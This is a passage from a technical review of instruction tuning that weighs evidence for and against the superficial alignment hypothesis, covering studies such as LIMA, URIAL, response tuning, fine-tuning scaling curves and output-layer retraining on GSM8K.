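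Single words can matter too. The 70-billion-parameter Llama trained only on garbled instructions could answer a question about adjective order when the question had misspellings or was missing its small words. In Alajrami and colleagues' examples, it failed when they replaced "correct" with "following", or deleted "sentence" and "order".

Yin and colleagues tested which parts of a task definition a trained model uses by removing phrases one at a time at test time and restoring any whose removal lowered the score. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this left 41% of the text and raised the score on new items from 50.3 to 53.1. The models used the definitions selectively. Across the definitions, the procedure kept 80% of the explanations of labels but only about a third of the descriptions of the input.

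*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning changes a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, so that they pick up more relations relevant to the instruction. Learning only a set of labels would be unlikely to cause this change, so the finding is some evidence that models learn more than the output format. It does not show how much the change contributes to the scores.

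The last step, that the gains come mainly from format, fits the results for T5 trained on one item per task, but not the results for FLAN. Wei and colleagues trained a control version of FLAN with data set names in place of instructions. It had the same opportunity to learn the answer format, but it did much worse than FLAN on held-out types of task, even when the test prompts also used data set names and so contained no unfamiliar instructions.

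### Formats that models fail to learn

Instruction-tuned models can lose much of their accuracy when only the answer labels on a multiple-choice exam change, which would be surprising if tuning taught mainly format. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 such models the same MMLU questions with the options labeled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and told them to respond with only the label. Average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals.

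The models scored low because they answered in the wrong format, not because they had lost the knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options, the same Llama model gave a valid Roman numeral only 10.6% of the time, so its score of 8.1% was close to the highest it could get. Many models wrote an ordinary number when the prompt asked for something else.

Lim and Lim then deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. Knowledge could no longer help, and any valid label would be right about a quarter of the time on MMLU. The models averaged 23.3% with numbers, but 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals, because so many of their answers were not valid labels. When the options were restored, deleting the format instruction lowered scores by 10.8 points with Roman numerals and 1.9 with numbers. The models therefore used the instruction, but not reliably.

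Lim and Lim also tested the base versions of five of the models, with and without three worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons, but it narrowed the gap between the kinds of label in only five. The base models already preferred some labels, and tuning often left that preference in place.

The set-up may exaggerate the problem. Lim and Lim compressed the models to 4-bit precision to save memory, ran the largest ones on only 5% of the questions, and accepted only the exact symbol as an answer. The prompts they print are plain text ending in "Answer:". If the models received them in this form, without the chat template they had trained on, that may explain some of the stray answers. Some models also did well. Qwen 32B, for example, scored between 78.7% and 79.9% on MMLU with all three kinds of label.

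### Base models that beat tuned ones

A model that has learned to rely on a particular format could even do worse than its base version when the format changes. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report such a case on GSM8K. They allowed each model 20 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows four of their pairs:

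| Model | Tuned, no examples | Base, no examples | Tuned, 8 examples | Base, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.84 | 86.50 | 85.82 | 83.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.02 | 97.72 | 97.42 | 96.21 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.15 | 90.82 | 91.51 | 95.37 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.63 | 98.86 | 95.83 | 97.88 |

Without examples, the larger base models score about 30 points higher than the tuned models. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models depend more on particular ways of prompting than on their own reasoning. But the base and tuned models were tested under different conditions.

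The base models wrote freely, and a small additional model extracted the answer. The tuned models had to put both their reasoning and their answer into JSON, a strict data format. For the base models, the software started from 20 different first tokens, which produces 20 different solutions. For the tuned models, it sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so low that most of the 20 attempts would have been nearly identical. Varied attempts help a great deal, because a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

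The form of the prompt probably explains much of the gap without examples. The three larger tuned models in the table could do the arithmetic, since they solved more than 90% of the problems when given eight examples, even though their attempts were presumably still near copies of one another. The scores without examples would also imply that a tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters is better at arithmetic than one from the same family with 14 billion, which is hard to believe. Munjal and colleagues do not say whether they used each model's chat template, so the template's share of the gap is unknown.

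Munjal and colleagues also compared the models on medical calculations, where the base versions again usually won. Those figures may be unreliable, because two unrelated base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error. On another set of math problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one grading program and 0.8 under another. They make no causal claim about instruction tuning and leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

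Other researchers have taken more care over the template. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can track a character's false beliefs. The main experiment gave base and tuned models the same prompts, which could put the tuned models at a disadvantage, so the researchers reran all 21 tuned models with questions in each model's own template. They also scored the odds each model gave to competing answers, so an oddly formatted reply could not count as an error.

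Base models do not always do better, either. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) benchmarked knowledge of statistical distributions, and the tuned version did at least as well as the base version in all six pairs of models. On several tasks, the base version scored zero and the tuned version scored above zero. Learning the output format could be enough to produce that gain, since even guesses in the right format would often score above zero.

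### Training data that rewards shortcuts

Grammatical structure is another surface pattern, besides labels. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether models connect a sentence's grammatical structure with its subject area. In their leading example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?", but it also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense sentence with a similar sequence of parts of speech.

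To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure. All sentences about countries shared one structure, for example, and all sentences about literary genres shared another. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed 94% of the facts in their original structure, but only 40% when a fact appeared in a structure from another subject area. It still scored 93% when words were replaced with their opposites and the structure stayed the same. Random words reduced the score to 13%, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of this experiment.

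Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague wording, such as one thing having "a fundamental association with" another, so that a sentence's structure was almost the only clue to which fact it was about. Their result shows that a model will learn to connect structure with fact when doing so helps it fit the training data, but not how often this happens with ordinary instruction data.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on prompts from FLAN's later data collection. When labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 on reworded versions of familiar templates and 0.48 on those of unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick did not fall. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it had not. Any model that is sensitive to wording will do worse on templates it has already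 failed, whatever the reason for the failure. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on these data, and they did not test reasoning models.

Instruction data can encourage shortcuts in another way, when the response would fit many different instructions. A one-sentence answer about a passage may serve equally well for "answer the question" and "summarize the passage". A model can learn to produce that sentence without learning what distinguishes the two requests. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measure this for each training example. With *I* for the instruction, *X* for the input, *Y* for the response and *I*₁ to *I*ₖ for other instructions that someone might give for the same input, the score is

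$$\log P(Y \mid X, I) \;-\; \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, I_1) + \dots + P(Y \mid X, I_k)}{k}$$

Suppose a model gives the response a probability of 0.20 under the true instruction, and 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 under four alternatives. The alternatives average 0.10, so the score is log(0.20/0.10), or about 0.69. If all four alternatives gave 0.20, the score would be zero, because the true instruction would predict the response no better than the alternatives.

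If low-scoring examples teach a model to neglect its instructions, training on high-scoring ones should help. Kadasi and colleagues tried this with three models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters and three instruction sets, keeping only 5% of the data. The best selection method beat random selection in eight of the nine combinations of model and instruction set, by an average of 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark scores, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark.

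That is weaker evidence than it seems, because random choice was one of seven methods compared and would come first in only about one of the nine combinations if all seven were equally good. Four of the methods were versions of the Task-Specificity Score. By chance, one of these four would come first in about five of the nine combinations. One did so in eight with 5% of the data and in five with 15%.

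## Evidence that instruction following is already present after pretraining

Learning the output format explains only part of what a model gains from instruction tuning. To answer a new request well, the model also has to recognize the task and be able to do it, and it may have learned both during pretraining. Researchers have tested this by using very little instruction tuning, or by replacing it with something that should not teach instruction following, and checking whether the model still follows instructions.

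### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means any training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant. In web text, a question may be followed by a careful answer, a joke or another question. According to the hypothesis, a base model can already produce all of these, and alignment teaches it to choose the careful answer.

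If so, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 examples: 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, 50 items from Super-NaturalInstructions, and 200 prompts that they wrote and answered themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Zhou and colleagues then trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples with SFT alone and called the result LIMA.

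Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They preferred GPT-4's response in 57% of comparisons, and preferred LIMA's or saw no clear difference in the other 43%. LIMA won or tied 46% of comparisons with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

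Zhou and colleagues graded some of the responses themselves and judged that LIMA met the requirements of 44 out of 50 prompts. On 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, such as a request for a stand-up comedy routine, it met the requirements of 16. Twenty prompts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the people who wrote most of the test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

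LIMA's training set had no conversations of more than one turn, and 15 of the model's 42 responses in ten test conversations failed. Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations and trained the base model again, after which only 1 of 46 responses failed. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the base model probably had most of this ability already. The same reasoning applies to the original 1,000 examples. But a small training set limits how much a model can learn without showing that it learned nothing new. The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis also doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", so it is hard to say what would count as new. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) therefore restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of the program that adapts the model.

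### Comparing tuned and base models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They compared the choices of a tuned model with those of its base model at every token of an answer:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always writing its most probable next token.
2. For each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
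3. The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researchers look up where the tuned model's choice ranks.
4. They call the position unshifted if the choice ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens in 1,000 answers were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two of them tuned with SFT alone, only 5% to 8% of tokens were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and the dog's weight and length were all unshifted. Shifts became rarer as an answer went on.

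This test makes agreement much easier for the base model, because at every position it continues the tuned model's answer so far. On its own, it would soon diverge from that answer. If it agreed with each of the tuned model's choices 77.7% of the time, independently, it would match only about 3.5 tokens on average before the first difference. Hewitt and colleagues make the related point that a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

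Two unrelated language models would also agree on many tokens, because much of any text is easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word. The 77.7% agreement would be stronger evidence if it were compared with the figure for such a pair. The kind of token that shifted is more informative, since a model that had learned many new facts from tuning should also show shifts at names and numbers.

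### A prompt in place of tuning

If tuning mainly changes the style of an answer and how it begins, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, a fixed text of 1,011 tokens placed before the user's question. It describes how a helpful and harmless assistant behaves and gives three example answers in a polished style, which open with a greeting and often include a numbered list. The base model's weights don't change.

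GPT models graded the answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity, engagement and safety. The base version of Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after tuning. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, below its chat version's 4.47 but well above the 2.90 it scored without URIAL's examples. Lin and colleagues caution that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and agents.

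Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores the answers to a question and a follow-up question from 1 to 10:

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
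| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, URIAL beat tuning only for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, the two models for which Lin and colleagues had reported success. The tuned versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4 scored far higher than URIAL, especially on the second answer. Part of that gap arises because URIAL's examples all have a single turn. With two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the second answer rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

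The tuned models in the table are finished products, and many had preference training as well as SFT. When Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples either in a prompt or for fine-tuning, the two methods scored almost the same on the first answer, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. A prompt can thus replace a small amount of instruction tuning for single questions, but not everything developers do after pretraining.

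Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from the way Lin and colleagues generated its answers. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, after reducing the probability of tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer without examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

### Training on responses without instructions

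Prompts and small instruction sets still show the model which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues removed this information with a method they call response tuning. They replaced every instruction in the 1,030 examples of LIMA's extended set with an empty string and trained the model on the responses alone, using the same loss as in ordinary instruction tuning. This makes good responses more probable in general, but cannot teach the model that a request for tiramisu calls for a recipe. At test time, the model received ordinary instructions, and a judge compared its answers with those of the same base model tuned on the full instruction-response pairs.

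The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Including the instructions in training therefore helped, but not much. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) independently introduced the same procedure and also found that the models could process instructions without training on any.

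Neither the wording of the turn markers nor the restatement of instructions in the responses explains response tuning's success. The markers around each turn contain the words "user" and "assistant", which might show the model what to do, but response tuning still won 41.8% of the time when the letters A and B replaced them. About a tenth of the responses begin by restating the instruction, so the model could have learned from them how instructions and responses are paired. When Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite these responses without the restatement, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before.

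Prompting gives a similar result. Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's three examples, leaving only the answers. Mistral-7B-v0.2 then scored 6.94 on the first answer, compared with 6.99 with the complete examples and 6.52 with no examples. Using only the questions lowered the score to 5.90. With six examples, the complete pairs had a clearer advantage, scoring 7.43 against 7.02 for answers alone, so the model did make some use of the pairing when it had more examples.

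### The response-ranking test

Response tuning can work only if the base model already connects instructions with suitable responses. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues drew two random pairs from Alpaca's training set, (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′), and checked whether the model gave the right response a higher probability than the other one:

$$p_{\theta}(y \mid x) > p_{\theta}(y' \mid x)$$

A model can pass this test and never write the right response. Suppose a base model is asked for a tiramisu recipe and, to use invented numbers, gives the recipe a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, a response about car insurance 10⁻⁸⁰, and a line asking for a cake recipe 10⁻²⁰. The model ranks the recipe above the insurance response, but it will write the line about cake. Response tuning raises the probability of text that looks like an assistant's answer, so the recipe becomes the most likely of the three.

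The base version of Llama-2-7B ranked the right response higher in 80.4% of cases, and the version tuned on LIMA's instruction-response pairs did so in 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%, so the base models had already learned the connection between instructions and responses, and tuning did not strengthen it.

A model can often pick the right response in this test by its topic alone, without having to tell a correct recipe from a bad one, or a summary of a passage from a translation of it. But long responses usually have a lower probability than short ones, so the right response can lose just because it is longer. The 80.4% may therefore underestimate how often the base model recognizes which response fits.

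### Training on a single task

Hewitt and colleagues next asked whether the training responses had to be good answers to general requests at all. They trained the two base models on one narrow task at a time and gave them the same general test. The scores are win rates against the model tuned on LIMA's pairs:

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
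| Requests for short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems usually wrote a biography or a recipe when asked for one. A model trained on math problems kept to the style of its training data when an instruction resembled a math problem. It answered other instructions normally, except that it tended to end with four hash signs and a whole number, as GSM8K solutions do.

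The exception was the model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most games start with one of a few moves, so the model put nearly all its probability on those moves when starting a response. That would fit Lin and colleagues' evidence that the first few tokens matter most, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test it.

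### Three hand-written rules

The last of these experiments involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote a few lines of code that adjust the probabilities of Llama-2-7B at every step:

$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid \text{text so far}) \; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid \text{text so far})}{Z}$$

Here *w* is a possible next token, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score, and adding *s* to the score multiplies the token's probability, relative to the others, by *e*ˢ. There are three rules:

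- The score of the end marker rises by 0.06 with each token of the response. After 100 tokens it is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely as before.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. "I" gets −5, for example, and "should" gets −6, because base models often used such words to refuse or avoid a request. Line breaks, list symbols and the exclamation mark get +1.
- Every token that has already appeared gets −1.5, which discourages repetition.

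With these rules, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of the three lowered it, to 10.4% without the rule about stopping, 16.3% without the fixed scores and 14.3% without the rule against repetition. None of the rules contains information about how to carry out a task, so the base model must already have had whatever ability its answers showed.

### Does tuning only elicit what is there?

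These experiments are strong evidence that base models connect instructions with responses before any tuning. The win rates do not establish the broader conclusion some researchers draw, that instruction tuning only elicits abilities the model already has and teaches it nothing new.

The models trained on poems or steered by the three rules won about 23% of their comparisons, far below parity, against a modest model with 7 billion parameters and 1,030 training examples. Hewitt and colleagues treat a win rate above 10% as a sign of reasonable responses, so the scores show that the models followed instructions, but not that they followed them well. Response tuning came much closer to parity, but against a model given the same small amount of ordinary tuning, so its success is not evidence about what a model learns from the million or so prompts in a current instruction set.

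Win rates also depend on style. A base model loses nearly every comparison because it rambles, repeats itself or replies with more questions, and fixing these habits is enough to win some comparisons. The judge may be lenient about facts. When asked how the US states got their names, one of the single-task models replied that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent, which is false. A test with checkable answers might show a larger gap between these shortcuts and full tuning, or no gap if full tuning adds no knowledge either.

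### What base models have already seen

A base model may follow instructions because its developers included instructions in the pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2-7B, so they repeated their main experiments with the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instructions. The results were similar. Ordinary web text, which includes forums and how-to pages, therefore seems to be enough to give a model a basic ability to follow instructions.

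The question is harder to settle for newer models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which solves 42% of the competition problems in MATH-500. They fixed the first two tokens of every response, a period with two line breaks and then the word "Okay", and let the model write the rest. The model then solved 78%, slightly more than the 75% solved by a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the same base model.

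The effect of "Okay" seems to come from mid-training, the late stage of Olmo 3's base training, rather than from ordinary pretraining. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in mid-training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training set and repeated that stage. Accuracy for responses that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as for "Okay". In another run, they also changed the data so that "Okay" introduced questions. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

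So the model had the ability before any instruction tuning, but its developers had trained it on text that demonstrated that ability. Mid-training does not fully explain the ability, since "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training and still did so after Wang and colleagues removed the word from the mid-training data.

A comparison of model families also suggests that early exposure to instructions matters. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) studied explanation by analogy in seven pairs of base and tuned models. Xu recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for prompts asking for an analogy and for prompts asking for a literal explanation. Subtracting the average activations for the literal prompts from the average for the analogy prompts gives a direction. Adding that direction to a model's activations while it answers a literal prompt should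 produce more analogies.

All the base models had such a direction. Adding the direction had little effect in the Gemma 2 base models, whose pretraining included no instruction data according to Xu. It partly worked in the Qwen 2.5 base models, whose pretraining did include instruction data. The base and tuned versions of Qwen had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical, while the similarity for Gemma was only 0.37 to 0.66.

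For Gemma, tuning seems to have done more than pick a format, because it reorganized how the model represents analogies and connected those representations to what the model writes. The evidence covers only one style of explanation and three model families, which differ in many ways besides their exposure to instructions. That difference in exposure may disappear as developers put more instructions into pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes 1.8-billion-parameter models whose developers turned the pretraining documents into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document.

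### What tuning changes inside a model

If tuning only adjusted style, its effects might be confined to the layers closest to the output, where the model selects its next word. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' activations stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The weights of the last layers also changed most during fine-tuning.

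That pattern fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but another experiment in the same paper does not. The researchers applied LoRA to only some of the layers and tested the models on GSM8K. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when they tuned the last fifth of the layers, compared with 19% when they tuned all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they tuned one block between the first and last fifths, compared with 28% for all layers. They tried several combinations of layers, so the best result probably overstates the advantage. Still, tuning only the last layers was not enough to improve the model's mathematics, which suggests that the largest changes are not always the most useful ones.

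They also exchanged blocks of layers between base and tuned models. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this changed the MMLU score by at most 0.3 points in the reported cases. These differences are consistent with tuning that leaves knowledge mostly unchanged, but they are too small to show which layers matter.

High similarity between activations can also hide substantial change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and examined the results with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a small number of active features, many with a recognizable meaning such as legal disclaimers or computer code. The activations kept a similarity of at least 0.96 to those of the original model, but after 2,000 entailment examples, the similarity of the features in a late layer had fallen to 0.557. Four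 of the ten features that Chopra classified as most disrupted in that layer concerned code, which is unrelated to entailment.

These features may exaggerate the change. Each one switches on only above a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can turn many of them on or off. The autoencoder had also learned its features from the model before fine-tuning. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further training on a single task. The result is a reason not to treat similar activations as proof that SFT changes little, but disrupted features don't show that the model gained a new ability.

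## How much fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model

The superficial alignment hypothesis leaves its main terms vague, so the same scores can be evidence for or against it. Suppose a base model solves few math problems and its fine-tuned version solves many. A supporter of the hypothesis can argue that the base model already had the ability and that fine-tuning only taught it to write out its steps, which is a matter of format. A critic can reply that working in steps is the ability to solve these problems, so fine-tuning taught the model that ability.

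Three groups of researchers have since replaced the vague terms with measurable ones: how many examples a model needs, which part of the network has to change, and how many bits of information the change takes. All three tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so their results can be compared.

### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on one task at a time, with between 100 and 10,000 examples. The scores roughly followed a power law:

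$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the score in percent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 48.0%, close to the 46.5% that a model trained on 1,000 examples actually scored. The fitted curves for Llama-3-8B imply these scores:

| Test | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Relative gain from ten times the data |
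|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 48.0 | 35% |
| Multi-step questions | 20.9 | 28.1 | 34% |
| IFEval, trained on Conifer | 45.7 | 55.5 | 21% |
| IFEval, trained on Dolly | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12% |
| Programming | 33.0 | 36.4 | 10% |

A hundred examples are not enough for math. The GSM8K curve reaches 62.4% with all 7,500 training problems. Leaked test questions do not explain the trend, which was similar on GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems. The two IFEval rows show that the type of example matters as well as the number. Conifer's prompts, like IFEval's, contain explicit constraints, while most of Dolly's do not.

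The power law is only a rough description. It gives a score of zero with no examples, although base models score above zero, and it gives scores above 100% on GSM8K beyond about 280,000 examples. For multi-step questions, it gives 28.1% with 1,000 examples, while the reported score, from a test of 100 questions, is 36%.

Pretraining still matters a great deal. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted curves to compare model sizes. On those curves, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores about 53% on GSM8K after 100 fine-tuning examples, while the 8-billion-parameter version scores about 47% after 1,000.

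A model's score can rise with more examples because it is learning something new or because an existing ability is becoming more reliable. To distinguish the two, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose checking what the base model can produce within a finite budget, such as 100 attempts. They count training as elicitation if it makes those answers more frequent, and as capability creation if it lets the model produce answers within the budget that the base model could not. The budget is necessary because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. Raghavendra and colleagues tested their models without worked examples in the prompt, so their scores do not show what the base models could have done with more help.

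### Style errors and reasoning errors

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined which kinds of mistakes disappear as the training data grow. Their GSM8K training answers follow a fixed format, with a series of sub-questions and answers followed by four hash signs and the final number. They used GPT-4o to check each wrong answer for departures from this format, reasoning errors and arithmetic errors. A single answer could contain all three.

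Format errors levelled off after 100 examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and then to its full size, in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. So the hypothesis holds for the style of these answers but not for their accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues say the models may have improved their reasoning or may have learned to apply it better, so it is unclear whether the ability was new.

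They also report that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors more closely than format errors. For math, the *r*² is 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors. This adds little evidence, because each figure rests on four versions of one model, and a wrong answer in the right format almost has to contain an error of reasoning or arithmetic.

The contrast between style and accuracy also affects how researchers should read win rates. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then compared the answers, using the grading prompt from the LIMA paper:

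| Training data | GSM8K, correct | GSM8K, preferred | Multi-step, correct | Multi-step, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| The task itself | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other, possibly because of GSM8K's terse answers. On the multi-step questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so a judge's preference is not always misleading. LIMA's good results were based on such preferences, mostly on open-ended requests, and provide little evidence about math.

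To test whether all knowledge comes from pretraining, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. They tested the base model and a version first trained on older multi-step questions. They gave each model the events either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, then asked questions that required combining an event with another fact, such as naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023.

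| Model | Before | Events through fine-tuning | Events in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Trained on multi-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Fine-tuning can therefore add usable facts, contrary to the strictest reading of the hypothesis, although both models still made up details about the events. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that earlier training on reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. Their fine-tuning results hardly support this, since the base model gained 25 points and the other model 28. The advantage is much clearer with the events in the prompt, where the base model gained 22 points and the other model 44. Some of that gap may exist because the base model wasn't answering properly, since a base model tuned only on LIMA's examples scored 48% with the events in the prompt.

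### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial by the part of the network that has to change. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. A last matrix, *W*, turns *h* into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues left the inner layers of the base model alone and trained only a correction to the last matrix:

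$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They trained the correction to reproduce the token probabilities of the finished, aligned model on the same text. Whatever it can reproduce counts as superficial, because the layers that relate words to one another have not changed. Whatever it cannot reproduce counts as deep. The results on GSM8K were:

| Model | Base | Output layer only | Aligned | Share of the gain |
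|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen, 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

Chen and colleagues highlight a figure of 58% of the gain in math, but this is the average for the two Llama models, and the shares for Mistral and Qwen are much smaller. For safety, the new output layer was nearly always enough. In Llama-2-7B, it cut the rate of maximally harmful answers to harmful requests from 66% to zero, the same as in the aligned model. In Mistral, it cut the rate from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the aligned model. The aligned models are finished chat models, and Llama 2's had been through RLHF as well as SFT, so these shares don't measure the effect of instruction tuning alone.

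One problem in the paper is to find the total price of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added 68, 80 and 55 and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the right number of dozens, but incorrectly added 204, 160 and 330 to get $894. The aligned model got the correct total, $694.

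The model multiplied the prices only because of the step-by-step layout, which Chen and colleagues regard as style, while they regard the addition as deeper knowledge. The change of style therefore accounted for much of the improvement in its mathematics. In this example, the correction improved the model's reasoning without changing the layers that carry it out.

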